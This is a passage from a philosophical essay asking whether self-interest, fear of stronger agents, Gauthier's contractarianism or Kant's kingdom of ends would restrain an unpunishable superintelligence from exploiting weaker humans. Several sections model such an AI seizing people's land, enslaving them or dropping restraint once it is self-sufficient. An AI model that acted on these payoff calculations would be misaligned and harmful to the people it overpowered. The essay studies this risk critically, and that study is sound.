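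This possibility also undermines the idea that patience protects the weak. Suppose that taxing people brings a superintelligence 6 per period. Seizing their land and running it with machines brings only 1 in the first period, because of the fighting, and 7 in every period after that. The superintelligence prefers to seize the land if its discount factor is above 5/6. In Thompson's model, patient agents spare people and impatient agents rob them, but with these numbers a sufficiently patient agent seizes the land.

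Having little to take can protect people. Olson observes that hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond subsistence to justify guarding. But an agent that wants nothing people make may still want the space and energy they use. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so some people hope that a superintelligence would leave it alone. Yudkowsky replies that an agent with no interest in people has no reason to give up even a tiny fraction of its wealth for them. A very slight concern for people might be enough when sparing them takes so few resources, but that would be kindness of the sort Hume described, not self-interest.

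Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient superintelligence to limit the damage it does, and that the greater the damage, the more they would be willing to pay. The main difficulty is that they would need to own something it wanted and could not take or make for itself, and Thompson describes this agent as indifferent to what people have.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, say people could offer surprise, creativity, empathy and culture to an AI that surpassed them. They think machines can't easily reproduce these things, and they urge people to "Surprise the AIs!" This might give an agent a reason to cooperate, but only if it valued human originality for its own sake. Even then, it might be satisfied with a small number of people, kept in whatever conditions made them most interesting.

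Mossakowski and Grass also discuss the Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players then cooperate, because cooperating always gives the other player more. They say this requires each side to understand what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to provide it, and be able to detect and respond to betrayal. They say current AI development meets none of these conditions. They put more hope in AI systems that follow moral norms of their own, since people could not enforce any equilibrium on an AI that had surpassed them. That hope may be sensible, but it relies on a moral motive instead of self-interest.

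### The possibility of a stronger agent

Self-interest might still restrain an agent that needs nothing from the weak if it had reason to fear somebody else. The Melians' warning that Athens might one day fall applies to any agent that may meet a stronger one. Let p be the probability that it meets a stronger agent that will treat it as it has treated the weak. Let L be what it would lose if that agent exploited it, and G what it gains by exploiting the weak now. Restraint is in its interest if

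p × L > G.

Suppose an agent gains 10 by exploiting a weaker neighbour and loses 200 if it is exploited in turn. If the probability p of that loss is 0.2, the expected loss is 40 and the agent should spare its neighbour. Any probability above 0.05 is enough. But if the meeting were 20 periods away and the agent's discount factor were 0.9, the expected loss would be worth only about 4.9 today, and the agent would do better to exploit its neighbour.

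Restraint can then spread along a series of civilisations, each of which finds a weaker one and later expects a stronger one to find it. Under one possible rule, each civilisation spares a weaker one that spared those below it, and exploits one that didn't. If the inequality holds at every step, no civilisation gains by breaking this rule. But exploiting everyone is also an equilibrium, because a civilisation that expects to be exploited whatever it does gains nothing by sparing others. So the argument shows that restraint could last if strong agents already practised it, but gives less reason to think they would start.

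An agent that knows it is the strongest can set p at zero. Weaker agents may then lose their reason for restraint too. If the second-strongest agent knows that the strongest will exploit it however it behaves, it has no reason to spare the third, and the rule unravels as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. Uncertainty about who is strongest prevents this, and such uncertainty may be hard to remove in a large universe. But a bare possibility of meeting someone stronger is enough only if the loss would be so great that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the gain.

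Arguments from tiny probabilities also face the problem that a stronger agent may follow some other rule. It might exploit everyone, reward obedience, or seek ruthless allies and despise those who spared the weak. Suppose that in the example there is also a probability of 0.16 of meeting an agent that exploits only those who were gentle. Restraint then lowers the expected loss by only (0.2 − 0.16) × 200, or 8, which is less than the gain of 10 from exploitation. Someone who thinks the kinder rule is much more likely needs evidence about what very powerful agents are like, and little of it exists.

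Even an agent that followed the kinder rule would have to find out how the other agent had behaved and decide whom to count among the weak. People who treat their poorer neighbours well but raise animals in factory farms might pass or fail, depending on whether the stronger agent counted the animals. Fear of a stronger agent can also lead an agent to exploit the weak, if what it takes from them helps it defend itself.

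One version of the argument works even if nobody finds out what the agent did. It relies on superrationality, the idea that agents who reason in the same way will reach the same decision, so each should make the decision it would like all of them to make. A strong agent that spares the weak for this reason can expect a stronger agent that reasons the same way to spare it. The stronger agent would be acting on the same reasoning, not rewarding the first agent.

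This version requires the agents to be alike in ways that lead them to the same decision. A much stronger agent may reason just as well as the others and still decide differently, because it knows that no one is more powerful. And if weaker agents would cooperate whatever it did, their decisions don't depend on its own, so it can exploit them without losing their cooperation.

A defender can answer that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew how strong it was. Given an even chance of being the one that gains 10 from exploitation or the one that loses 200, it would choose a policy of sparing the weak, because it would give up an average gain of 5 to avoid an average loss of 100. Once it knows that it is the strongest, however, it gives up 10 by keeping to the policy and gets nothing in return. It might still have a reason to keep to it, but that reason would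 have to come from some view of what rationality requires rather than from its own interests.

### How fair the terms would be

Olson's ruler takes as much as possible over time. Suppose that people would produce 100 without taxes, and that each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. At a rate of 50 per cent, they produce 50 and the ruler collects 25. At 40 or 60 per cent the ruler collects only 24, so the ruler chooses 50 per cent. People keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had without taxes.

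Olson regards such people as better off because under anarchy roving bandits would have robbed them. Thompson's monopolist is the only robber in the model, so its presence makes people worse off even when it restrains itself. They gain from the arrangement only if the alternative already includes the theft that the monopolist could commit. Both sides would have more under a fixed payment of 30 than under the tax, but only if the ruler could commit to not taking the rest.

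A ruler with a larger stake in the economy can have reason to take less from it. In another of Olson's examples, an autocrat stops at a tax rate of one-third because the last dollar collected reduces national income by three dollars, which costs the autocrat a dollar in lost tax. A ruling majority that also earned a third of the country's market income would lose a further dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate. But a ruler's stake can also extend to owning people. Thompson observes that a superintelligence that enslaved people would have reason to give them food, healthcare and education as far as these raised their output. By the same logic, it would have no reason to look after anyone who could no longer work.

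Weaker parties get better terms from trade when several strong parties compete. Leeson quotes a traveller who complained that villagers with plenty of cloth asked higher prices than his party could afford. A caravan with no competitors could have offered villagers only slightly more than they got by producing for themselves. The model would count both as voluntary trade.

Fear of a stronger agent doesn't guarantee fair terms either. An agent that takes 90 per cent of what the weak produce, and later has to give 90 per cent of its own output to a stronger agent, has received the same treatment it gave. If stronger agents copy whatever share it takes, it will weigh its gains against its risks in choosing that share. Suppose it would gain 10 units by taking everything from the weak and lose 200 if a stronger agent took everything from it. If p is the probability of meeting a stronger agent,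 each unit it leaves to the weak saves it 20 × p units on average. When p is 0.2, it saves 4 units for each one it gives up, so it would leave the weak everything. When p is 0.04, it saves only 0.8 of a unit, so it would take all it could, although nothing about the weak has changed.

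## Gauthier's view that it is rational to be disposed to keep fair bargains

An agent that knows it is the strongest has no reason to restrain itself out of fear of a stronger one. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier looks for a reason that doesn't depend on fear. He argues that even an agent that cares only about its own gains should become disposed to keep fair bargains, including those it could break unpunished. Like Hobbes, he assumes that people need not care about one another, but he rejects Hobbes's view that they need a state to force them to keep their agreements.

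### Two kinds of agent

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will benefit it most, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does its part in a mutually beneficial scheme, even when cheating would benefit it more, as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

According to MacIntosh (1992), in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, a constrained maximiser cooperates if three conditions hold and defects otherwise. It must do at least as well if everyone cooperates as it would if everyone defected. Its share must be fair. And given how likely the others are to do their part, it must expect more from cooperating than it would get if everyone defected.

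Suppose two constrained maximisers meet once, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each can see the other's disposition. Both cooperate and get 3. A straightforward maximiser in the same population gets only 1, because the others recognise it and won't cooperate. Gauthier concludes that an agent choosing between the dispositions would choose constraint. He adds that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition it was rational to adopt, so cooperating is rational even though defecting would give a higher payoff at the time.

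In Gauthier's argument, others refuse to cooperate with a straightforward maximiser before it has broken any agreement, so the argument doesn't depend on punishment and applies even to a single encounter. But, like Hobbes's reply to the Foole, it gives an agent that does as well alone no reason to be disposed to keep fair bargains.

### How well agents must read one another

Gauthier's early version of the argument seemed to assume that agents could see one another's dispositions perfectly. After Derek Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with reasonable accuracy but not with certainty.

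*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out the resulting calculation. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one, which recognises it and exploits it. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When neither cooperation nor exploitation occurs, both players defect. With the payoffs above, a constrained maximiser then expects

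1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,

since it gains 2 when it finds a partner and loses 1 when it is exploited. A straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 4rq, since it gains 4 whenever it fools someone. Constraint is the better disposition when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

Suppose half the population is constrained. Constraint then has the higher expected payoff only if recognition is more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects 1.5 and a straightforward one 1.4. If only one agent in ten is constrained, the ratio must be above 6.5, and if none are, constraint never has the higher expected payoff.

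So the argument gives an agent a reason to join a population that already has enough constrained maximisers, but not to be the first. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation and still finds the argument defective. Franssen argues that it applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If the others were choosing their dispositions too, r would depend on their choices, and the newcomer couldn't treat it as given.

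The condition is harder for a strong agent to meet. Suppose it gets n instead of 1 when cooperation fails. It then gains 3 − n from being trusted and 5 − n from fooling a partner, and loses n when it is exploited. When half the population is constrained, the condition becomes p/q > 5/(3 − n).

| Strong agent's payoff without cooperation | How many times likelier recognition must be than exploitation |
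|---|---|
| 1 | more than 2.5 |
| 2 | more than 5 |
| 2.5 | more than 10 |
| 2.9 | more than 50 |
| 3 or more | no ratio is enough |

As n approaches 3, the gain from being trusted shrinks toward zero, while the gain from cheating never falls below 2. If exploitation were impossible, an agent with n = 2.9 would still have a reason to be constrained, but the gain would be at most 0.1 per encounter.

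Power may also make an agent's disposition harder to detect. Suppose an agent is never fooled by a cheat but could fool a constrained partner half the time. In the ordinary dilemma, it gains 2 when it and its partner both cooperate and 4 when it fools its partner, so constraint has no advantage even if constrained partners always recognise each other. If it can fool them more than half the time, it does better as a cheat.

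The ring of Gyges is an extreme case of this. Gauthier replies to Glaucon that a truly just person has feelings about justice and doesn't accept its constraints only because they are needed, so they would stay honest with the ring on. That may be true of people who acquired a sense of justice while others could still see their actions. But Gauthier's reply gives someone who already has the ring no reason to acquire a sense of justice.

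Ordinary people may well act as if others could detect their intentions. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, assume that a player who decides to defect thinks the other player may notice, perhaps by sensing guilt, and respond. The assumption lets them reproduce many regularities in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. This supports the idea that visibility encourages cooperation, but only among players whom the other's response affects.

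### How Gauthier divides the gains

Gauthier thinks a rational agent is disposed to cooperate only on terms that are nearly fair, a disposition he calls narrow compliance. An agent that accepted any terms better than no cooperation would invite others to exploit it. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem with how he defines narrow compliance, and Koons (1994) proposes a fix in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*.

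To find fair terms, Gauthier imagines a bargain. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other below its fallback. These claims are usually incompatible, so somebody must concede. Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of what the party stood to gain:

(claim − share)/(claim − fallback).

His rule, minimax relative concession, selects the division in which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible.

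Suppose two neighbours can produce 100 units of food together, and that without an agreement the stronger gets 40 and the weaker 10. The stronger claims 90 and the weaker claims 60. If they settle on 65 and 35, each gives up 25 of a possible gain of 50, a relative concession of one half. Any other division would require one of them to concede more. They share the surplus of 50 equally, but the stronger neighbour ends up with nearly twice as much food because it would have had more without an agreement.

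We can apply the same rule to the earlier repeated dilemma, where the strong player's fallback was 3 and the weak player's was 1. If the weak player always cooperates and the strong player cooperates part of the time, the strong player can claim 4.33 and the weak player 3. They settle on 3.67 and 2, which requires the strong player to cooperate in two rounds out of three. The weak player does better than when the strong player cooperated in every other round, which gave it 1.5.

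These terms also restore some of the motive that the strong player lost under equal shares. It gains 0.67 from being trusted and 2 from cheating, and would lose 2 on average from being exploited. If half the population is constrained, the strong player should be constrained too when recognition is more than 6 times as likely as exploitation.

A player can't cooperate two-thirds of the time in a single encounter, so the players would need a lottery to decide whether the strong player cooperates. MacIntosh argues that if it is rational to keep the bargain, it is also rational to abide by a lottery that carries it out, even though nobody enforces the result. What counts as fair can depend on which kind of lottery is available. In one of MacIntosh's cases, a lone defector gets 100 and the other player gets 1, while each gets 3 if both cooperate. A shared lottery could give each an average of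 50.5. If each could only toss a separate coin, the average would be 26.5, and with no lottery the best they could do together would be 3 each.

### The Lockean proviso

Under minimax relative concession, the stronger neighbour would gain from robbery if its 40 units included stolen food. Gauthier prevents this with the Lockean proviso, adapted from John Locke's theory of property. Nobody may worsen another's position except to avoid worsening their own, and a person worsens another's position if the other would have done better in that person's absence. In one of Gauthier's examples, someone fishing upstream dumps waste that pollutes the water of someone fishing downstream. Since the polluter benefits by making the other worse off, the polluter must either pay compensation or dispose of the waste another way.

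Suppose each neighbour would have 25 units without the other, and the stronger has 40 only because it takes 15 from the weaker every year. Under the proviso, both fallbacks are reset to 25, so the neighbours get 50 each instead of 65 for the stronger and 35 for the weaker.

Gauthier defends the proviso partly by arguing that bargains based on coercion don't last. He imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves agree to serve voluntarily. Both sides would gain, because the masters would save the expense of coercion and the slaves would escape the violence. But once the masters had given up their power, the former slaves would have no reason to go on serving them. Masters therefore have good reason to doubt such a bargain if it really disarms them, but masters who kept their weapons could go back to coercion.

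The stronger neighbour has a reason to accept the proviso as long as 50 is more than it can get by theft. Suppose it could instead force the weaker neighbour to work for it, keep 60 and leave the weaker neighbour 10. Equal shares would then make it worse off. Gauthier accepts that mutual benefit takes precedence over fairness here, and applies the proviso only as far as everyone can still gain from cooperating. The fairest terms that meet this condition would give the stronger neighbour just over 60. It might well insist on 75, the share minimax relative concession would give it if the bargaining started from 60 and 10.

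Gauthier writes that morals arise from "the rational agreement of equals". Among unequals, he says, one party may do best by coercing the other, and on his theory it would have no reason to refrain. Others can condemn the coercion but can't show that it is irrational. So his argument applies only to unpunishable agents that still want something they can get only from willing partners.

### Whether a rational disposition makes each act rational

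Even for those agents, a rational disposition may not make the acts it leads to rational. MacIntosh raises this difficulty in *Two Gauthiers?* using Gauthier's own definition of a rational choice as one that maximises the chooser's expected payoff. By that definition, keeping a bargain is irrational when cheating has a higher expected payoff, however useful it was to become someone who keeps bargains. A shopkeeper might deter thieves by becoming someone who would chase them into heavy traffic, but if a thief comes anyway, running into the traffic is still foolish.

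Gauthier can reply that an agent that reconsiders whenever it would gain by cheating isn't a constrained maximiser, and that its partners would notice because agents are translucent. This reply is reasonable while partners are still deciding whether to trust the agent, but weaker once they have done their part. Suppose an agent becomes unpunishable only after others have helped it, and no longer needs anyone's trust. Its disposition to keep bargains has already brought it every benefit it can, and Gauthier must still explain why the agent should act on that disposition.

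He could also say that the agent should change its preferences so that it values keeping its bargains. Keeping them would then best satisfy its preferences, and the conflict would disappear. An agent that expects to need partners has a selfish reason to make this change if it can. An agent that is already self-sufficient has no such reason, but one that made the change earlier might still keep its bargains after becoming self-sufficient.

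### Whether the proviso assumes what it should prove

Contractarians such as Gauthier try to derive moral rules from agreement among self-interested agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this. If they need prior moral rules to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement adds, but if they allow any starting point, the result may be what John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". The proviso looks like one of these prior moral rules, and an agent that gains by ignoring the proviso can ask why it should accept it.

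Gauthier answers that the weak have no reason to keep a bargain that rewards past coercion, so a strong agent that wants their willing cooperation must accept a fair starting point. But the strong agent can likewise threaten to refuse any bargain that ignores its power. If the neighbours fail to agree, the stronger keeps its 60 and the weaker is left with 10. The weaker might still hold out, especially if it would rather be coerced than consent to bad terms, but rational self-interest does not imply that the stronger must give way first.

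### Whether consideration should depend on power

Many people would object to Gauthier's conclusions even if his argument were sound. On his view, how considerately an agent should treat others depends on what they can offer it and how well they can detect its intentions. Suppose a powerful landowner depends on a mechanic to repair a pump. The landowner has a reason to treat the mechanic fairly, but this reason weakens as other mechanics arrive, and vanishes if the landowner buys a pump that never breaks. The mechanic can suffer just as much as before. A landowner who became a better liar would likewise have less reason to be honest. (People who can contribute nothing have no claims on this view at all.)

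The theory also seems to give the wrong reason for treating people well. Most people think the mechanic's pain matters in itself, but under the theory it counts against a beating only because it affects what the landowner can expect to gain from cooperation.

Gauthier can answer that his theory allows people to care about one another, and that those who do have a further reason to be kind. He was looking for a reason that would also apply to those who don't care. He adds that people who cooperate on good terms often come to care about their partners. This is plausible for human beings but needn't hold for every rational agent. With this reply, Gauthier can still explain why self-interested people often cooperate, but he concedes that the weak lose his theory's protection as they become less useful to the strong.

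### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier eventually gave up constrained maximisation. *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his later judgement that the orthodox theory of rational choice is "mistaken". In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational agents should cooperate to reach an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to what the others do. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. On this view, cooperating is rational in itself, so Gauthier no longer has to derive its rationality from the usefulness of being disposed to cooperate.

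According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier's later theory no longer treats the choice of terms as a bargain. It divides each party's gain from cooperation by the most that party could have gained, and selects the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. Gauthier calls this maximin proportionate gain. With the same fallbacks and maximum claims, the division is the same as before, because the fraction a party gains and the fraction it concedes always add up to one. If the neighbours start from 25 each, each gets half of a possible gain of 50.

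For a strong agent, the change in the definition of rationality matters more than the change in the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome in which the strong player defects and the weak player cooperates is also Pareto-optimal, since any change that helps the weak player makes the strong one worse off. An agent could therefore accept that outcomes should be optimal and still take 5 and leave the other player 0. Only the rule about proportionate gains excludes this, and Gauthier gives the agent no motive except self-interest to follow it.

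### Moehler's weaker principle

Michael Moehler, who also starts from Hobbes, objects in *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* that Gauthier assumes a power of commitment that the standard theory of rational choice does not allow. Moehler instead looks for a rule that agents would follow even if they decided case by case and always pressed their advantage.

Moehler's rule, the weak principle of universalisation, applies when shared moral ideals and every other peaceful method have failed to settle a dispute that threatens the peace. It first gives each party enough to live on, if the goods in dispute allow it, and then divides the rest according to bargaining power, using the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two parties are disputing 100 units, each needs 10 to survive, and the stronger has enough bargaining power to get 95% of whatever is divided. Without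 the guarantee, the weaker party would get 5 and starve. With it, the weaker party gets 10 plus 5% of the remaining 80, for a total of 14, and the stronger gets 86.

Moehler's agents want lasting peace more than they want to win any particular dispute. They choose a principle without knowing what position they will occupy in future conflicts, and must expect to be sometimes strong and sometimes weak. None of them would accept a principle that might leave them to starve. A guarantee against starvation also protects the strong, because someone facing starvation has nothing to lose by fighting. On Moehler's account, breaking the principle is irrational because it threatens the peace that the agent most wants, so the agent needs no special power of commitment to keep it.

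Moehler deliberately avoided expressing this theory as a formal game, but others have tried to. A model by Alexis Louaas supports a version of the principle, but it assumes that agents meet repeatedly and are willing to give up present gains for future ones. Moehler regards such models as useful supplements that can't capture the whole theory, and points out that real agents are not infinitely patient.

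The argument depends on Hobbes's assumption of rough natural equality, under which nobody can be sure of winning every conflict. This is realistic for most human disputes, including many between rich and poor, and it gives even a very powerful party a reason to guarantee subsistence if it might one day be weak. But an agent that knows it will win every conflict can have peace by defeating anyone who resists, and it won't need the guarantee itself.

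## Kant's view that reason binds the powerful as members of a kingdom of ends

Moehler's guarantee protects the weak only from agents that might one day be weak themselves. Kant, by contrast, argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that duties apply to all rational beings whatever they want, so they bind even an agent with nothing to fear or gain. He describes rational beings as members of a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community in which everyone both makes and obeys the laws.

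### How the kingdom follows from the categorical imperative

Hobbes, Olson and Gauthier give reasons that depend on what an agent wants. "Keep your word if you want to keep your partners" gives no reason to an agent that has no use for partners. Kant calls such commands hypothetical imperatives. He argues that a duty would have to be a categorical imperative, a command that applies whatever the agent wants. It would also have to apply to every rational being, so it couldn't rest on feelings or needs that only human beings have.

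Kant states the categorical imperative in several ways, which he regards as versions of one law. According to the first, an agent should act only on maxims, or policies, that it could at the same time will as universal laws. Someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it fails this test, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them.

The second version concerns value. The things people want have worth only because they are wanted, so they can't support a command that applies to everyone. But Kant says that every rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, and that all the others do so on the same grounds. So nobody may use rational nature, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. The dishonest borrower violates this rule because the lender cannot share the borrower's purpose. An unpunishable agent that breaks its covenants,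 which was a hard case for Hobbes, violates it too.

The third version explains where the law gets its authority. If a law came from outside an agent, the agent would need some interest in obeying it, such as hope of reward or fear of punishment, and an agent without that interest could ignore it. An unconditional law must therefore come from the agent's own reason. Kant calls this autonomy, and concludes that every rational being should regard itself as making laws for all rational beings.

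The kingdom of ends combines these ideas. If all rational beings make universal law, and each must treat the others as ends, they live under common laws that each could have made. *About the Groundwork* explains that Kant calls this community a kingdom, or *Reich*, because its members regulate how they may use one another.

Strength has no bearing on membership, because Kant forms the idea of the kingdom by setting aside the personal differences between rational beings and the content of their private aims. He holds that everything in the kingdom has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, and skill and hard work have a market price. A being capable of morality has a dignity, for which there is no equivalent. On Gauthier's view, a landowner who buys a pump that never breaks has less reason to treat the mechanic well. In Kant's terms, the pump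 lowers the price of the mechanic's labour but does not affect the mechanic's dignity.

Hume's weaker creatures would be full members of the kingdom of ends because they were rational. Kant excludes animals because he classes beings without reason as things, which have only relative worth. His criterion protects weak people whom Hume left to the kindness of the strong, but it gives no direct protection to creatures that can suffer and cannot reason.

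Unlike Gauthier's constraint, Kant's law also applies when others break it. Kant says that a rational being must follow the laws of the kingdom of ends even though it can't count on others to follow them, or on nature to make it happy for doing so.

A very strong agent makes it harder to believe that the different versions amount to the same law. An agent certain that it will never need help could will a law under which nobody helps anybody, because it would lose nothing under that law. Kant notices a similar gap in the Golden Rule, because many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. The second version closes the gap by requiring each agent to further other people's ends as far as it can, whether or not it will ever need their help. Roemer's formal theory lacks this requirement because it uses only the idea of acting as one would like everyone to act.

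At this stage of the *Groundwork*, Kant claims to have shown only what a categorical imperative would have to be like, and not yet that anyone is bound by one.

### The sovereign of the kingdom

The kingdom can have a sovereign, which Kant calls its supreme head. Ordinary members make the laws and are subject to them, while the sovereign makes them without being subject to anyone else's will. Kant says that duty applies equally to all members but not to the sovereign. If an agent too powerful to be punished counted as sovereign, Kant would seem to have released it from duty, much as Hobbes released God.

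The sovereign must be completely independent, have no needs, and have unlimited power to carry out its will. For Kant, a duty is an action that the moral law makes necessary for a will that might choose otherwise. The sovereign has no duties because it has what Kant calls a holy will, which always agrees with the law and never needs to overcome a contrary inclination. Its freedom from duty therefore doesn't permit it to exploit anyone.

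An agent can be unpunishable without meeting any of these conditions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strong player with a fallback of 3 is unpunishable under equal shares but would still like to have 4, and Thompson's superintelligence wants zinc. An agent that wants ever more of something always has needs, however powerful it is, and its power doesn't make its will good. Such an agent is immune from coercion, as the sovereign is, but it remains an ordinary member with the same duties as the people it could overpower.

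Kant comes close to discussing this case in a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He imagines the most exalted being he can conceive of apart from God, "a great Aeon", and sees no reason why, if each of them does his duty in his own position, the Aeon should have a right to command while Kant has only a duty to obey. He makes an exception for God, the only being to whom the concept of duty doesn't apply. Hobbes also makes an exception only for God, but he bases it on irresistible power, so any being with the same power would qualify, whereas Kant's exception requires a perfect will as well.

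According to the *Groundwork*, even the sovereign can't decide what other rational beings are worth and must judge them by their moral conduct alone, because their relation to something more powerful doesn't change what they are. In later work, Kant distinguishes the legislator of a law, who announces it and attaches penalties, from its author, whose will creates the obligation. Only the being under the obligation can be the law's author. A powerful agent therefore can't give others a duty to obey its commands by forcing them to comply.

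A critic could fairly complain that Kant makes the sovereign safe by definition, which is no comfort to anyone facing a being with unlimited power and a bad will. The passage does establish that, for Kant, Glaucon's man who is strong enough to resist justice is under the authority of the same law as everyone else. It does not show that he will obey that law, and in his political writings Kant is pessimistic about whether he will.

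### Devils, rulers and masters

Kant's politics relies heavily on force. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he argues, against those who say that only angels could maintain a republic, that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a state. Each devil needs general laws to survive but secretly wants to exempt itself from them. The solution is a constitution under which their selfish aims hold one another in check, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

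Kant's solution for devils works only if every devil needs the laws and is weak enough for the others to resist. Their constitution wouldn't restrain a devil that could survive alone and defeat all the others combined. Hobbes's reply to the Foole has the same limit.

Von Platz, in *Kant and the Question of Economic Inequality*, takes the passage to mean only that a just state doesn't require unusually virtuous citizens, because justice demands outward conduct, which force can secure. Von Platz prefers this simpler reading to the view of some readers that Kant designed his whole theory of the state for evil beings. Von Platz points out that Kant argues in the *Doctrine of Right*, his main work on law, that even well-disposed people need public law, because without it they can never be secure against one another's violence.

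The same point applies to a benevolent agent that nobody can restrain. Its neighbours may come to no harm, but their only security is its own judgement of what it owes them. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that if only one party could physically affect another, and they had no common law, this would still be a state of war. He thinks such one-sided power gives both sides a reason to leave the state of war and live under law, whereas Hume thought it put the weak outside justice.

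A state needs somebody to enforce its laws, however, and that person becomes a new unpunishable agent. Kant accepts this in *Theory and Practice* (1793), where he argues that every subject may use the law to coerce every other subject, but nobody may coerce the head of state. If someone could, that person would be the real head of state, and someone else would have to stand above them, and so on without end. Kant therefore forbids rebellion even against a tyrant who has broken the original contract.

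He still rejects Hobbes's conclusion that a ruler can do subjects no injustice, which he calls "quite terrifying". The people keep rights against the ruler that they cannot give up, though they may not enforce them. Their only safeguard is "freedom of the pen", which lets them criticise the ruler's measures in public. Kant supposes that the ruler means well and has made a mistake that criticism will help to correct. Allowing criticism may be sensible advice to a well-meaning monarch, but it gives subjects no protection against one who knows what they suffer and doesn't care. Kant knew that such rulers existed. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he describes heads of state who treat the country as their property and go to war as a kind of amusement, since it takes nothing from their feasts and hunts.

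In the sixth proposition of *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argues that a human being living among others needs a master, because selfish impulses tempt everyone to seek exemption from laws they want for the rest. But the master must also be a human being, and so needs a master too. Whether one person or several hold power, each of them "will always abuse his freedom" if nobody above them enforces the law. Kant concludes that the problem has no complete solution, because human nature is like wood too crooked to make anything perfectly straight.

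These passages suggest that Kant wouldn't have expected the moral law to reliably restrain a human being who can't be punished. This is consistent with the *Groundwork*, which concerns what rational beings ought to do. Kant blames the abuse of power on selfish animal impulses, so his pessimism may not extend to an agent without them. But such an agent could still have aims that conflict with other people's, and Kant would then have to show that its reason would override those aims.

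### Korsgaard's argument from acting for reasons

The *Groundwork* left a gap between describing the moral law and showing that an agent must accept it. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary American philosopher, tries to fill it in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She asks what gives moral claims their authority over us, a question that becomes urgent when acting morally is hard. Her answer starts from the fact that even a selfish agent acts for reasons.

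1. A reflective agent can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. It then needs a reason before it can act.
2. What it counts as a reason depends on its practical identity, a description under which it values itself, such as parent, citizen or friend.
3. It could give up any one of these identities. If it gave up all of them, it would have no reason to do anything.
4. It needs some identity only because it is a reflective being that acts for reasons. Korsgaard calls this its humanity.
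5. Its humanity is therefore the source of all its reasons, and it must value its humanity if it is to act at all.
6. Reasons are public. If an agent's own humanity gives it reasons, other people's humanity gives it reasons too, so it must value theirs as well.

In a passage quoted by Philosophy News, Korsgaard completes the fifth step of the argument and concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true". If the argument works, an agent that has a reason to do anything has a reason to respect the weak, even if no one can punish it. The agent can't reject this conclusion on the grounds that it needs nothing from the weak, because the argument doesn't depend on such a need.

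Critics have focused on the last step. A strong agent can admit that it values its own humanity and that weaker agents have just as much reason to value theirs. It might still deny that their reasons give it any reason to act. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to capture her queen without gaining any reason to help.

Korsgaard replies that this objection treats reasons as private objects inside each person's mind. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons must be shareable in the same way, so that a reason one person gives another has some force for both. The analogy with language is persuasive about understanding reasons, but the chess player does understand her opponent's reasons. Korsgaard also needs to show that anyone who understands another person's reason thereby has some reason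 to act on it, and the analogy doesn't establish that.

*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* notes that philosophers have repeatedly criticised this step, but defends a qualified version of the conclusion on the basis of moral feeling. It identifies an agent's humanity with the agent's awareness of its own perspective, and argues that valuing one's own perspective involves valuing other people's. This account is plausible for people who readily imagine how things look to others. It is harder to extend to an agent that lacks moral feeling, a problem Hume's appeal to humanity also faced.

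The fifth step is also open to doubt. An agent could think that its goal matters in itself and that its power of choice matters only as a means to it. Korsgaard's later restatement of the step, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, makes its assumption easier to see. She says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. That fits someone who pursues a career or a friendship better than it fits an agent that wants the universe to contain more paperclips and doesn't think of them as good for itself.

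### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), objects to constitutivism, the general strategy behind Korsgaard's argument. Constitutivism holds that certain norms bind agents because following them is part of being an agent, much as trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess. Bagnoli (2025), in *The sanctioner's dilemma*, summarises Enoch's objection as saying that the argument presupposes an interest in being an agent, and someone might be content to be a "shmagent". A shmagent does things much as agents do but lacks whatever commitment the philosopher has built into agency. Telling it that it isn't really an agent gives it no reason to change, just as someone who enjoys moving chess pieces into pretty patterns may not mind hearing that this isn't chess.

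The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which is already something agents do. Bagnoli accepts a version of this reply, in which human beings can violate the norms of reason but can't escape them. She acknowledges that the claim is contested.

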